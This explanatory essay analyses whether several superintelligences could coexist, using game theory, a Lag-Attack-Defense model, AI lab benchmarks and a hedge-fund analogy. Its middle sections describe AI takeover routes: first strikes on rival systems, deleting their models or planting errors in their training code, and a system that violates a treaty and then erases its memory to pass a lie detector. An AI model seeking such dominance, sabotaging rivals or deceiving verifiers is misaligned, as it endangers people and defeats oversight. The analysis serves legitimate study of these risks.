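# Several Superintelligences at Once: Rivalry, Agreements to Divide the World, and Whether They Would Last

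## What it would mean for several superintelligences to coexist

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field that matters. It would outperform them in physics, in persuasion and in running a company or a war by the kind of margin that chess programs have had over grandmasters for years. Several such systems may exist at once, built by different companies or governments and pursuing different goals, with none able to overpower the rest. People who have thought about this case disagree on how long it would last and on whether the systems would compete or agree to divide the world among themselves.

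Most discussion has assumed that a single system ends up in charge. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, calls that assumption monotheism and the alternative polytheism. On Millidge's reading, even *AI 2027*, which has a leading American system and a Chinese one close behind, ends with one ruler, since the American system either takes over or joins forces with the Chinese one.

The number of systems that survive also affects humanity's chance of having a friendly one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft of *The Polarity Problem*, suppose each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If ten systems survive, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That figure assumes the ten chances are independent, which is doubtful if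 developers train their systems in similar ways. A single friendly system also may not help much if the other nine can make a deal without it.

### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. A singleton can contain any number of people and programs with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, provided that no rival can resist it.

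A multipolar outcome is a future shaped by several superintelligences, none of which can dominate the others. The nuclear powers are a rough human parallel, since the United States, Russia and China can each do the others terrible damage but none can rule the others. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) distinguishes a multipolar scenario from an "ecosystem" scenario. In the multipolar scenario, it is technically possible for one system to dominate as a "singleton", but treaties, politics or the systems' dealings with one another prevent it. In the ecosystem scenario, AI capabilities stall before any system could dominate. An ecosystem would therefore be much safer from takeover, because its balance would depend on technical limits rather than on anyone's good behavior.

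A multipolar world becomes a singleton when one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder overpower every rival. Takahashi defines this more precisely as having an effective answer to every move the opponents could make. For many problems, the computation needed rises steeply with the number of variables, so a large increase in computing power improves foresight only slightly. Takahashi concludes that a system would need orders of magnitude more computing power than its rivals to be sure of beating them, but allows that a system that gains a temporary edge by chance might make it permanent before the others catch up.

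The usual example, the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, is contested. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and that the bombers might not have got through. Readers also argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by epidemics and many local allies. If it is unclear even in hindsight who held a decisive advantage, a superintelligence deciding whether to attack might also have to guess.

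### Ways of dividing the world

Under a division agreement, each system takes its own territory, industry or share of resources and leaves the rest to the others. Some writers call this a divide-and-conquer agreement, which can be confusing because "divide and conquer" normally means splitting one's opponents to beat them one at a time. In this kind of agreement, the systems stay on peaceful terms and divide what they conquer, including whatever humans owned before.

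The familiar way to divide control is by territory. One system might take the Americas and another Eurasia or, in the longer term, each might take its own group of stars. Such borders have some basis in physics. As Takahashi notes, the speed of light limits how quickly a system can respond to events far from its main hardware, so each system should find its own neighborhood easier to defend than a distant one.

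The systems could instead divide control by industry or task, with one making computer chips and another running the power supply. Each would then depend on the other for something essential. That might deter them from breaking the agreement, or it might let one extort the other.

A third method is to divide energy and matter by percentage. For example, one system could get 60 percent of the Sun's output and the other 40 percent, wherever they collect it. Percentages can match almost any balance of bargaining power, which borders and industries often cannot, but both sides need meters they trust.

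Finally, the systems could divide the world by time. They might take turns with a shared facility, or one might have the larger share for the first thousand years and the other afterwards. An impatient system and a patient one could both gain from such a trade, but the patient one would have to believe that its partner would still hand over the larger share after a thousand years of faster growth. These arrangements are possible in principle, but nobody has seen AI systems negotiate anything on this scale.

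Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton covers even a moral code, if the code enforces itself and coordinates behavior across the whole world. By that standard, a division of the world that no party could ever break would be a singleton, while one that each party keeps only as long as it benefits from doing so would still be multipolar. Much of the disagreement about whether a division would last is about which kind the systems could build.

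### Where the question comes from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one AI project could overtake the world. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors, in a repeating cycle.

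Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that plans to privately use a set of tools to improve those same tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could improve the tools people use to build computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team had publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not take over any industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison and preferred the human brain, which did take over. He thought the most important factor was how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next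 improvement, and that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak.

Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when early wins make later wins easier, or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products narrow it. Two other factors bear directly on coexistence. Competitors that adapt to different niches may all survive, and competitors that own shares in each other care less about who wins. Yudkowsky accepted the list and in 2008 added "compacts", or binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. In the history Hanson drew on, our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread with far less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking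 more easily.

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post for the same reading group, cautions that the small space the book gives them does not indicate a consensus in favor of a singleton, and names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal person on the other side. Much of the chapter concerns wages and population in an economy of cheap digital workers. Its last part points out that a world that starts out multipolar may not stay so, which any account of coexistence has to address.

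Coexistence could end with one side winning. Two projects might reach superintelligence a few days apart, with neither able to overpower the other at first. With research running thousands or millions of times faster than human research, the next major breakthrough might take hours, and a lead of a few days could become decisive. Bostrom adds that digital minds with backup copies have less to fear from retaliation, which makes a first strike less risky. He also raises the main objection, which is that if spying and copying speed up as much as research does, a few days' lead gives no more advantage than it did before.

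Superintelligences could also avoid wars and arms races by treaty, and a system whose goals need only limited resources should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. Bostrom saw three obstacles. First, each side must be able to check that the other complies, but a leader could order a violation, erase the memory of having ordered it, and then pass a lie detector. Second, someone may have to punish violations, and an agency strong enough to do that would in effect be a singleton. Third, the parties must agree on the split. A system that could bind itself first, and prove it, might refuse any deal that gave it less than 99 percent of the gains. If its rival had also bound itself to reject unfair offers, the result would be no deal or a war. Bostrom nevertheless thought that a negotiated singleton might arise almost at once, though he left open the possibility of a conflict that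 never ends. These arguments all rest on first principles and an analogy with human treaties.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, captures both the hope for a deal and the fear of cheating. Police question two prisoners separately. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. The same structure fits two superintelligences, A and B, that have agreed to divide the world. Each can keep to its share or encroach on the other's. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The values are illustrative.

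| | B keeps to its share | B encroaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A encroaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they play once. If B keeps to its share, A gets 5 by encroaching and 3 by keeping to its own share. If B encroaches, A gets 1 by encroaching and 0 by keeping to its share. Encroaching is better for A in both cases, and B has the same payoffs, so both encroach and each gets 1 instead of 3. Promising beforehand to keep to their shares doesn't change this unless something penalizes breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible.

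Repetition can create a penalty for breaking the agreement. Suppose the two play round after round with no known last round, and each keeps to the division until the other breaks it, then encroaches forever. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. If technology raises the prize for a surprise attack from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 3/4, and a system with a discount factor of 0.6 that used to keep the agreement now has reason to break it.

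Even patient systems may not keep the peace. If each expects the other to encroach forever, both will, because neither gains by stopping alone. An agreement also fails if the systems know which round will be the last. Nothing deters cheating in that round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The most important assumption for superintelligences is that the victim of a breach survives to punish it. If encroaching once would give A a decisive strategic advantage, there is no next round, so the game becomes one-shot and both sides encroach.

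### Three views and where they part

The first view is that one system would soon defeat or outgrow the rest, because a small lead in self-improvement compounds. The second is that a few would remain rivals for a long time, as large hedge funds compete in the same markets without any one taking all the money. The third is that the systems would see that fighting wastes what they could share, and would agree to divide the world or to merge into one system with a mix of their goals.

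The first view differs from the other two on how fast a lead grows compared with how fast rivals can copy the leader's advances, and on whether a surprise attack could ever be decisive. The second and third differ on whether an agreement to divide the world could outlast a shift in power that leaves one side wanting more than its share, and on whether a superintelligence could bind itself to its promises firmly enough to give its rivals good reason to believe them.

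## The view that one system would soon defeat or outgrow the rest

A leading system could end up without serious rivals in two ways. It could disable the others before they can defend themselves, or it could leave them in peace and grow until they no longer matter. The arguments for both are mostly theoretical, though some of the quantities they use now have rough counterparts among the leading AI companies.

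### A race between attack and defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the first way to a comparison of times. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, two systems both seek power, and one appears some time after the other. Each goes through a "takeoff", which starts when the system comes into existence and ends when it pursues its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. A system may finish takeoff before it is superintelligent. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense in place, and a finished defense stops all later attacks.

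The model has four durations: takeoff time (T), which is the same for both systems, attack time (A), defense time (D) and lag time (L). Lag time is the lead, measured from the start of one takeoff to the start of the other. Counting from the moment the first system begins its takeoff, its attack can come at T + A. The second system starts later, so its defense is ready at L + T + D. The first system wins if

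T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D.

Takeoff could last a week or ten years without affecting who wins, as long as it takes both systems the same time. This is surprising, given how much of the debate since Hanson and Yudkowsky has been about the speed of takeoff. Each day of lead gives the attacker one more day to act before the other system's defense is ready. If an attack and a defense each take ten days, any lead is enough for the attacker to win. If the attack still takes ten days but the defense takes only four, the defender survives if the lead is shorter than six days.

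Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to get a probability from guesses about them. One uses only their order from shortest to longest. The leader is sure to win if either the lead or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time. In their example, someone expects a lead of months, an attack that takes days, and a defense that takes about half as long as the attack.

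| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the leader can also win in the last two rows. For example, with an attack time of ten days, a lead of seven days and a defense time of five days, the attack comes two days before the defense is ready.

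The other way is to give each duration an average and a standard deviation. When the lead averages 60, attack time 6 and defense time 3, the leader is almost certain to win. When the lead averages 15, attack time 30 and defense time 3, its chance falls to about 0.003. In that second case, L + D − A averages −12. If the standard deviations are 3 for the lead, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defense, the total has a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the total is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above its average.

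Much of that confidence comes from the narrow spreads. If the averages stay the same but the standard deviation of the lead is 15 instead of 3, the leader's chance rises from 0.003 to about 0.22. Both 0.92 and 0.003 are therefore worked examples of what follows from a set of beliefs, not forecasts.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward the view that attack is faster than defense, by analogy with computer security. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. Defense may gain the advantage once the defender has the resources to find nearly all the flaws.

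Finding a flaw is also only part of defending against it, because the defender must then install a repair on every machine. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied repairs that the developers had written but that had not yet reached users. This delay favors the attacker unless the defender can update all its machines very quickly.

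### When a leader would choose to attack

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it compare the value it places on each outcome. Call the value of winning W, the value of a failed attack F and the value of not attacking N, and let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of success. Attacking is better when pW + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently when

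p > (N − F)/(W − F).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 50. The leader should attack if it estimates its chance of success at more than 20 percent. If retaliation or a loss of trade lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success justifies an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty, partly because a rival left alone might later overtake the leader and attack first.

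The second system could attack too, but it would have to make up for its late start. Its attack succeeds only if L + A < D, and it is undefended while it prepares one, so it will usually do better to defend.

In the model, attack also becomes less attractive for everyone when the systems are uncertain who leads. A system might be sure that six months separate it from its rival but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind. It then has less reason to expect its own attack to work and more reason to expect an attack from its rival, and both push it toward defense. Secrecy between AI projects could therefore make a takeover less likely. The usual view is that rivals are less likely to fight when they have good information about each other, but that view depends on their being able to strike a bargain, which the model leaves out.

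The other change is to add rivals. To end up alone, the leader has to satisfy A < L + D against every one of them while splitting its resources between the attacks, and each rival might also attack it. If the leader had an independent 0.92 chance of beating each rival, its chance of beating five would be about 0.66. The chances would probably not be independent, though, since an attack that works on one system may work on others with similar software. Five near-identical rivals might therefore be not much harder to beat than one.

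The model's weakest assumption is probably that relative strength doesn't matter. In the model, whether an attack succeeds depends only on whether it comes in time, however much more capable the attacker is. Bostrom had argued the opposite, using the example of a takeoff that lasts a year. The system takes nine months to climb from human level to the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. A project with a six-month lead therefore gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. For Bostrom, this gap in capability makes the lead decisive, so the shape of the takeoff matters a great deal.

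### Growing past the rivals

If two systems' capability grows exponentially, doubling every d months, a system that is m months ahead is 2^(m/d) times as capable as the other. If capability doubles monthly, a three-month lead makes a system 8 times as capable as its rival and gives it 89 percent of their combined capability. If capability doubles yearly, the same lead makes it 1.19 times as capable and gives it 54 percent. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If capability doubled at that pace, a three-month lead would make a system 1.26 times as capable as its rival.

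These ratios do not grow with time. If both systems keep doubling monthly, the leader is 8 times as capable after a year and still 8 times as capable after ten. The absolute gap becomes enormous, but the rival's resources grow at the same rate. Compounding alone therefore does not show that one system will leave the others behind, and one of two further things must also be true.

The leader may grow at a faster rate than its rivals. If it doubles every five months and a rival doubles every six, the ratio between them doubles every 30 months. The leader might manage this by spending its larger income on more computing power, or by using a better AI model for its research than anyone else can buy. But it would have to keep the advantage for years while its rivals copy what they can.

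Alternatively, growth could speed up as capability rises. The table compares two systems that follow the same path, one starting three months after the other. The figures are illustrative and give the leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's.

| How growth depends on capability | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (growth proportional to the square root of capability) | 4.00 | 1.78 | 1.31 |
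| Exponential growth (doubling every three months) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Accelerating growth (proportional to the square of capability, with no limit at month 25) | 1.16 | 1.23 | 4.00 |

The lead fades if returns diminish, but if growth accelerates, it looks harmless for two years and then rises sharply. A week before month 25, the ratio between the two systems is about 14 and still rising. Real growth would hit some physical limit before it became infinite. The rival would reach the same limit three months later, so the leader would have three months to use its advantage.

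### What a decisive lead would require

Self-improvement can turn a lead into a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader doubles its capability many times before the next system starts doing the same. The number of doublings is the length of the lead divided by the time each doubling takes. With a six-month lead and a doubling every week, the leader gets 26 doublings, which multiply its capability by about 67 million. If each cycle of improvement requires training a new model for three to six months, the same lead allows one or two cycles.

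Early writers who argued for a very fast takeoff often pictured an AI system thinking at the speed of a computer processor, taking billions of steps a second. Today's language models write at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, and a more capable successor usually needs a long training run on chips that take months or years to build and install. Some improvements are much quicker. A system can rewrite the software around its model in an afternoon, and it may learn to use its existing model more effectively. No one knows how far such improvements can go without new training.

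Whether one system outgrows the rest also depends on how much each cycle of self-improvement adds. Each equal reduction in a language model's prediction errors has required multiplying the training resources, which suggests diminishing returns. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades, which suggests returns can hold up for a long time. Both are weak evidence here because neither involved a system redesigning itself.

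Finally, the leader has to turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Winning political influence or buying up the world's chips would probably take years. A cyberattack could be much faster. The leader might delete a rival's models or, less visibly, plant small errors in its training code to make its next model worse. But the rival's computers would be guarded by AI systems only slightly less capable than the leader, so the result depends on the balance between cyberattack and defense, as in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. A leader that cannot attack quickly has to keep its lead until slower methods work, and by then its rivals may have joined forces against it.

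### A leader that declines to grow

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), examines why the strongest system might hold back. It starts from a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, at no cost. An AI system that is stronger than every other agent and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything. Gans then makes power costly. The system still takes everything if, at every level of strength, becoming a little stronger gains it more resources than it costs, and if it can begin by taking from or trading with the weakest agents. The other agents in the model are humans who cannot form coalitions.

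The result changes when Gans assumes that a system can improve only by building specialized AI systems for each task. To gain power as fast as possible, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have to switch on a second system whose goal is to accumulate power. The second system would become stronger than its maker and would have no reason to hand over anything for paperclips. The first AI therefore faces the same control problem that humans face with AI, and Gans concludes that it would leave the second system off.

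The argument fails if the first system can build a successor that shares its goals, or can improve itself directly. It also looks weaker with several superintelligences than with one, because a system that expects a rival to build a successor may risk building one it can't control rather than face certain defeat. Still, if controlling a successor is hard even for a superintelligence, the leader may have to slow down to build one safely, which gives the others time to catch up.

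### The gaps between laboratories in late 2026

No company has released a superintelligence, but the present race gives some idea of how long leads last. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI's best public model had matched that score by November 26. Google was not far behind, with Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026).

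Who leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. A system strong in one field and weak in another would have trouble knowing whether it was ahead, and that kind of uncertainty favors defense.

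Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail proprietary ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a public proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open models released since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out, with no obvious trend. If progress speeds up, the same lag in days means a larger gap in capability.

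All these comparisons cover public models, and the companies have better ones in private. Parekh describes a measure OpenAI published of how well its models predict text, where lower scores are better. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and an unreleased model about 0.73. Two companies with equally good public models could therefore have private models that are months apart. If times are in days and an attack takes a month, a two-week lead between public releases would be close to the case in which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of victory at 0.003. On the same assumptions, a private lead of two months would make the leader's victory almost certain.

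### Is the pace itself increasing?

The best evidence on whether AI research is speeding up comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

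How this affects a lead depends on which companies are speeding up. If every leading company doubles its pace, a three-month lead becomes worth what a six-month lead was worth before, and the ratio then stays constant. If only Anthropic doubles its pace, the ratio keeps growing. METR studied one company, so its estimate can't show which is happening. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both concern measurement, so the drop need not mean that Anthropic is pulling away.

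The strongest argument for a single winner depends on each acceleration causing further acceleration, as in the last row of the growth table. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if this happens, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One doubling of pace is as consistent with a one-time increase as with the start of a runaway process.

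The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are a small piece of evidence about whether rivals can copy a developer's methods. Anthropic says they remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that rivals could use its methods to catch up, and that it can keep at least some of those methods secret.

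### An ending in which one firm stops the others

Some leaders of these companies openly discuss among themselves the possibility of a single winner. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Long Yue (龙玥), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gave a fuller account of the report. Altman favored an international agency to enforce safety standards, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Another proposal, which he called the "Demis plan" after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, would merge the main laboratories or pool what they produce.

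Altman called the remaining proposal the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky. The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use the economic power it gained to deprive every other developer of computing power, or "melt" their GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Altman said this was obviously bad and that he included it only for completeness. He was listing proposals, not predicting which would happen. The account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

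As reported, the plan combines both routes to a single winner, since the company would first outgrow its rivals and then disable them. It would have to finish before anyone else achieved recursive self-improvement. Chips are also spread across many owners and countries. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. An American company that controlled every chip in the United States would still have to deal with those in other countries.

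## How a few large hedge funds coexist

People who expect several superintelligences to remain rivals use finance as their model. Hedge funds and trading firms hire some of the world's best mathematicians and programmers, spend heavily on computers and compete for the same profits, yet after several decades none of them has absorbed the rest.

A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions, such as pension funds, and invests it with few legal restrictions. Its managers can buy assets they think are underpriced and "short" those they think are overpriced, which means borrowing an asset, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Most large funds also use leverage, or borrowed money, to make bigger bets. A proprietary trading firm trades its owners' money instead. Many of these firms are market makers, which constantly offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher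 one, and earn the difference.

Citadel and Millennium, two of the largest hedge fund firms, are multi-manager firms, which divide their capital among many separate teams, or "pods", that trade different strategies. According to *The Dominance of Multi-Strategy "Pod Shop" Hedge Funds*, the firm gives a team more or less money depending on its results, while a central risk staff watches every position and can step in if a team exceeds its limits.

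### Whether the industry is an oligopoly

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to consider how the others will respond. The hedge fund industry has far too many funds to be one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gathered data on more than 25,000 funds that have operated since 1990 (Peck, 2026, *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*). With Intelligence's *Billion Dollar Club Report* counted 533 firms with more than $1 billion each at the end of 2024. Together they held about 82 percent of the industry's $4.1 trillion, and only a few billion dollars separated the five largest.

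Hedgeweek reported that Millennium managed $72 billion in December 2024 and Citadel $66 billion, both roughly double their size five years earlier. Each had less than 2 percent of the industry's assets. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. If no firm has more than 2 percent, the total cannot exceed 200.

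The largest firms appear to hold a bigger share of the industry when borrowed money is included. Hedgeweek's *Multistrategy hedge funds face rising risks from leverage and crowded trades* (2026) describes a study by the research company PivotalPath of ten big firms. At the end of 2025, these firms had $360 billion of investors' capital but $2.2 trillion in gross assets, more than three times as much as in 2018. The IMF figures that Peck reports imply about $5 trillion of capital and $12.6 trillion of gross assets for the whole industry. The ten firms therefore had about 7 percent of the capital and 17 percent of the gross assets, though these shares are rough because they combine two sources.

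In May 2026 the Federal Reserve found that hedge fund leverage was near its all-time high and that a few large funds accounted for much of it. Fan Zhijing (樊志菁) reported on the Chinese news site Yicai that by November leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013. New money is also going to the largest firms. HedgeCo.Net's *Inflows Do Not Diversify a Crowded Book* (2026) reports that firms with more than $5 billion took in $36.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while those with $1 billion to $5 billion lost $2.3 billion.

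The hedge fund industry as a whole is not an oligopoly, though it may become more like one. Some narrower markets within it are closer to that description. The blogger tmychow argues in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that a few firms dominate each asset class in proprietary trading, but gives no market shares to support this. Hedge funds hold only about 5 percent of the assets of non-bank financial institutions, according to a report on the IMF's findings by Liu Yanan (刘亚南) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Much of their profit comes from trading with the institutions that hold the other 95 percent rather than with each other.

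### Why more money stops helping

Capacity is the amount of money a trading strategy can absorb before its own trades remove the profit. When a fund buys an underpriced share, it pushes up the price, and a large enough purchase closes the gap between price and value that the fund hoped to profit from.

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, 2004) models this. In the model, managers differ in skill, each manager's returns fall as the fund grows, and investors judge skill from past results. Money flows to a good manager until the fund is so large that investors expect no more from it, after fees, than from an index fund. A more skilled manager can use more money, though still a finite amount, and so ends up with a larger fund. The benefit of the extra skill goes to the manager in fees.

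Berk and Green wrote about mutual funds, which usually accept whatever money arrives. Hedge funds can refuse money or give it back. Citadel has returned $25 billion in profits to its investors since 2017, and Point72 announced its first such return in 2024 after its assets passed $35 billion, according to Hedgeweek. A firm that earns fees on its investors' money would have little reason to return it if it could invest more of it equally well. But funds sometimes return money for other reasons. Walleye Capital gave some back after its worst month since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026).

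Suppose a strategy's yearly return starts at 40 percent and falls by 2 percentage points for each $1 billion invested in it. A fund that has the strategy to itself earns the most by investing $10 billion, no matter how much money it has. That investment returns 20 percent, or $2 billion. An eleventh billion would reduce the return on all eleven to 18 percent and the profit to $1.98 billion.

Suppose a second fund discovers the strategy. If one fund invests $y billion, the other earns the most by investing $(10 − y/2) billion. When each invests about $6.7 billion, neither can earn more by changing its own investment. The return is then 13.3 percent and each fund earns about $0.89 billion, so together they make less than one fund would alone. The table extends the example to more funds.

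| Funds using the strategy | Total invested ($ billion) | Return | Profit per fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.3% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 6.7% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 3.6% | 0.07 |

Real strategies do fade in this way. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and shorted those that had done best. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. Competition for the same trades probably explains part of the fall, and changes in how exchanges worked may explain some too.

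Capacity limits the size of a strategy, but a firm can keep growing by adding strategies, which is how the multi-manager firms became so large. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, multi-strategy funds tracked by the fund administrator Citco returned an average of 22.7 percent in 2025 when weighted by size, while the median fund returned 11.2 percent. The larger funds must have done better than the smaller ones, which is the opposite of what capacity alone would suggest. One year of data from one administrator is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that capacity will always hold back the biggest firms.

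Good strategies and the people to run them may still be scarce. With Intelligence's *Top multi-strats back at least 100 managers* estimates that multi-manager firms have placed up to $55 billion with outside managers, and that Millennium has placed the most. These firms are paying independent managers to run money they could give to their own teams.

### When each fund keeps to its own strategy

Suppose there are two strategies like the one in the table, and two funds that could each use both. If they compete in both, each fund earns about $0.89 billion per strategy, or $1.78 billion in total. If each fund keeps to a different one, it earns $2 billion, so both would gain by specializing.

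However, each fund has a reason to break this arrangement. If fund B keeps $10 billion in its own strategy, fund A can put $5 billion into it as well. The return there falls to 10 percent, so A earns an extra $0.5 billion and B's profit drops from $2 billion to $1 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two superintelligences that have divided the world. If A's move would start permanent competition in both strategies, A does better to stay out when its discount factor is at least 0.69. Businesses rarely have a yearly discount factor that low, so the threat of competition should be enough to deter A, provided that B can see what A has done. But funds hide their positions, and B might blame the lower return on bad luck or a third fund.

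The two funds can also end up specializing without any threat or agreement if entering a new strategy is expensive. Fund A has to hire people, buy data and learn from its mistakes. If that costs more than $0.5 billion a year, A has no reason to enter as long as it expects B to keep its $10 billion invested. If A expects B to cut its investment to $6.7 billion, A can earn $0.89 billion by entering, so only a cost above $0.89 billion would keep it out. An explicit agreement to stay out of each other's markets would be a cartel.

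### Secrets, microwave towers and newcomers

Secrecy makes it harder for new competitors to enter. According to tmychow, some proprietary trading firms bar departing employees from working for competitors for up to three years, and confidentiality agreements still bind them afterwards. Firms also go to court to protect their secrets. Renaissance Technologies sued Millennium in 2003, and Jane Street has sued it more recently. In 2014 G-Research used a private prosecution to send a former researcher to prison for stealing its trading secrets. A fund that can keep its methods secret can stay profitable in its specialty even if it is weak elsewhere.

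But the secrets get out, mostly because the people who know them change jobs. Goldman Sachs Asset Management warned that multi-manager firms often poach staff from one another and that their strategies are converging, which could erase what makes each firm different. Firms that use the same methods are also more likely to suffer the same losses.

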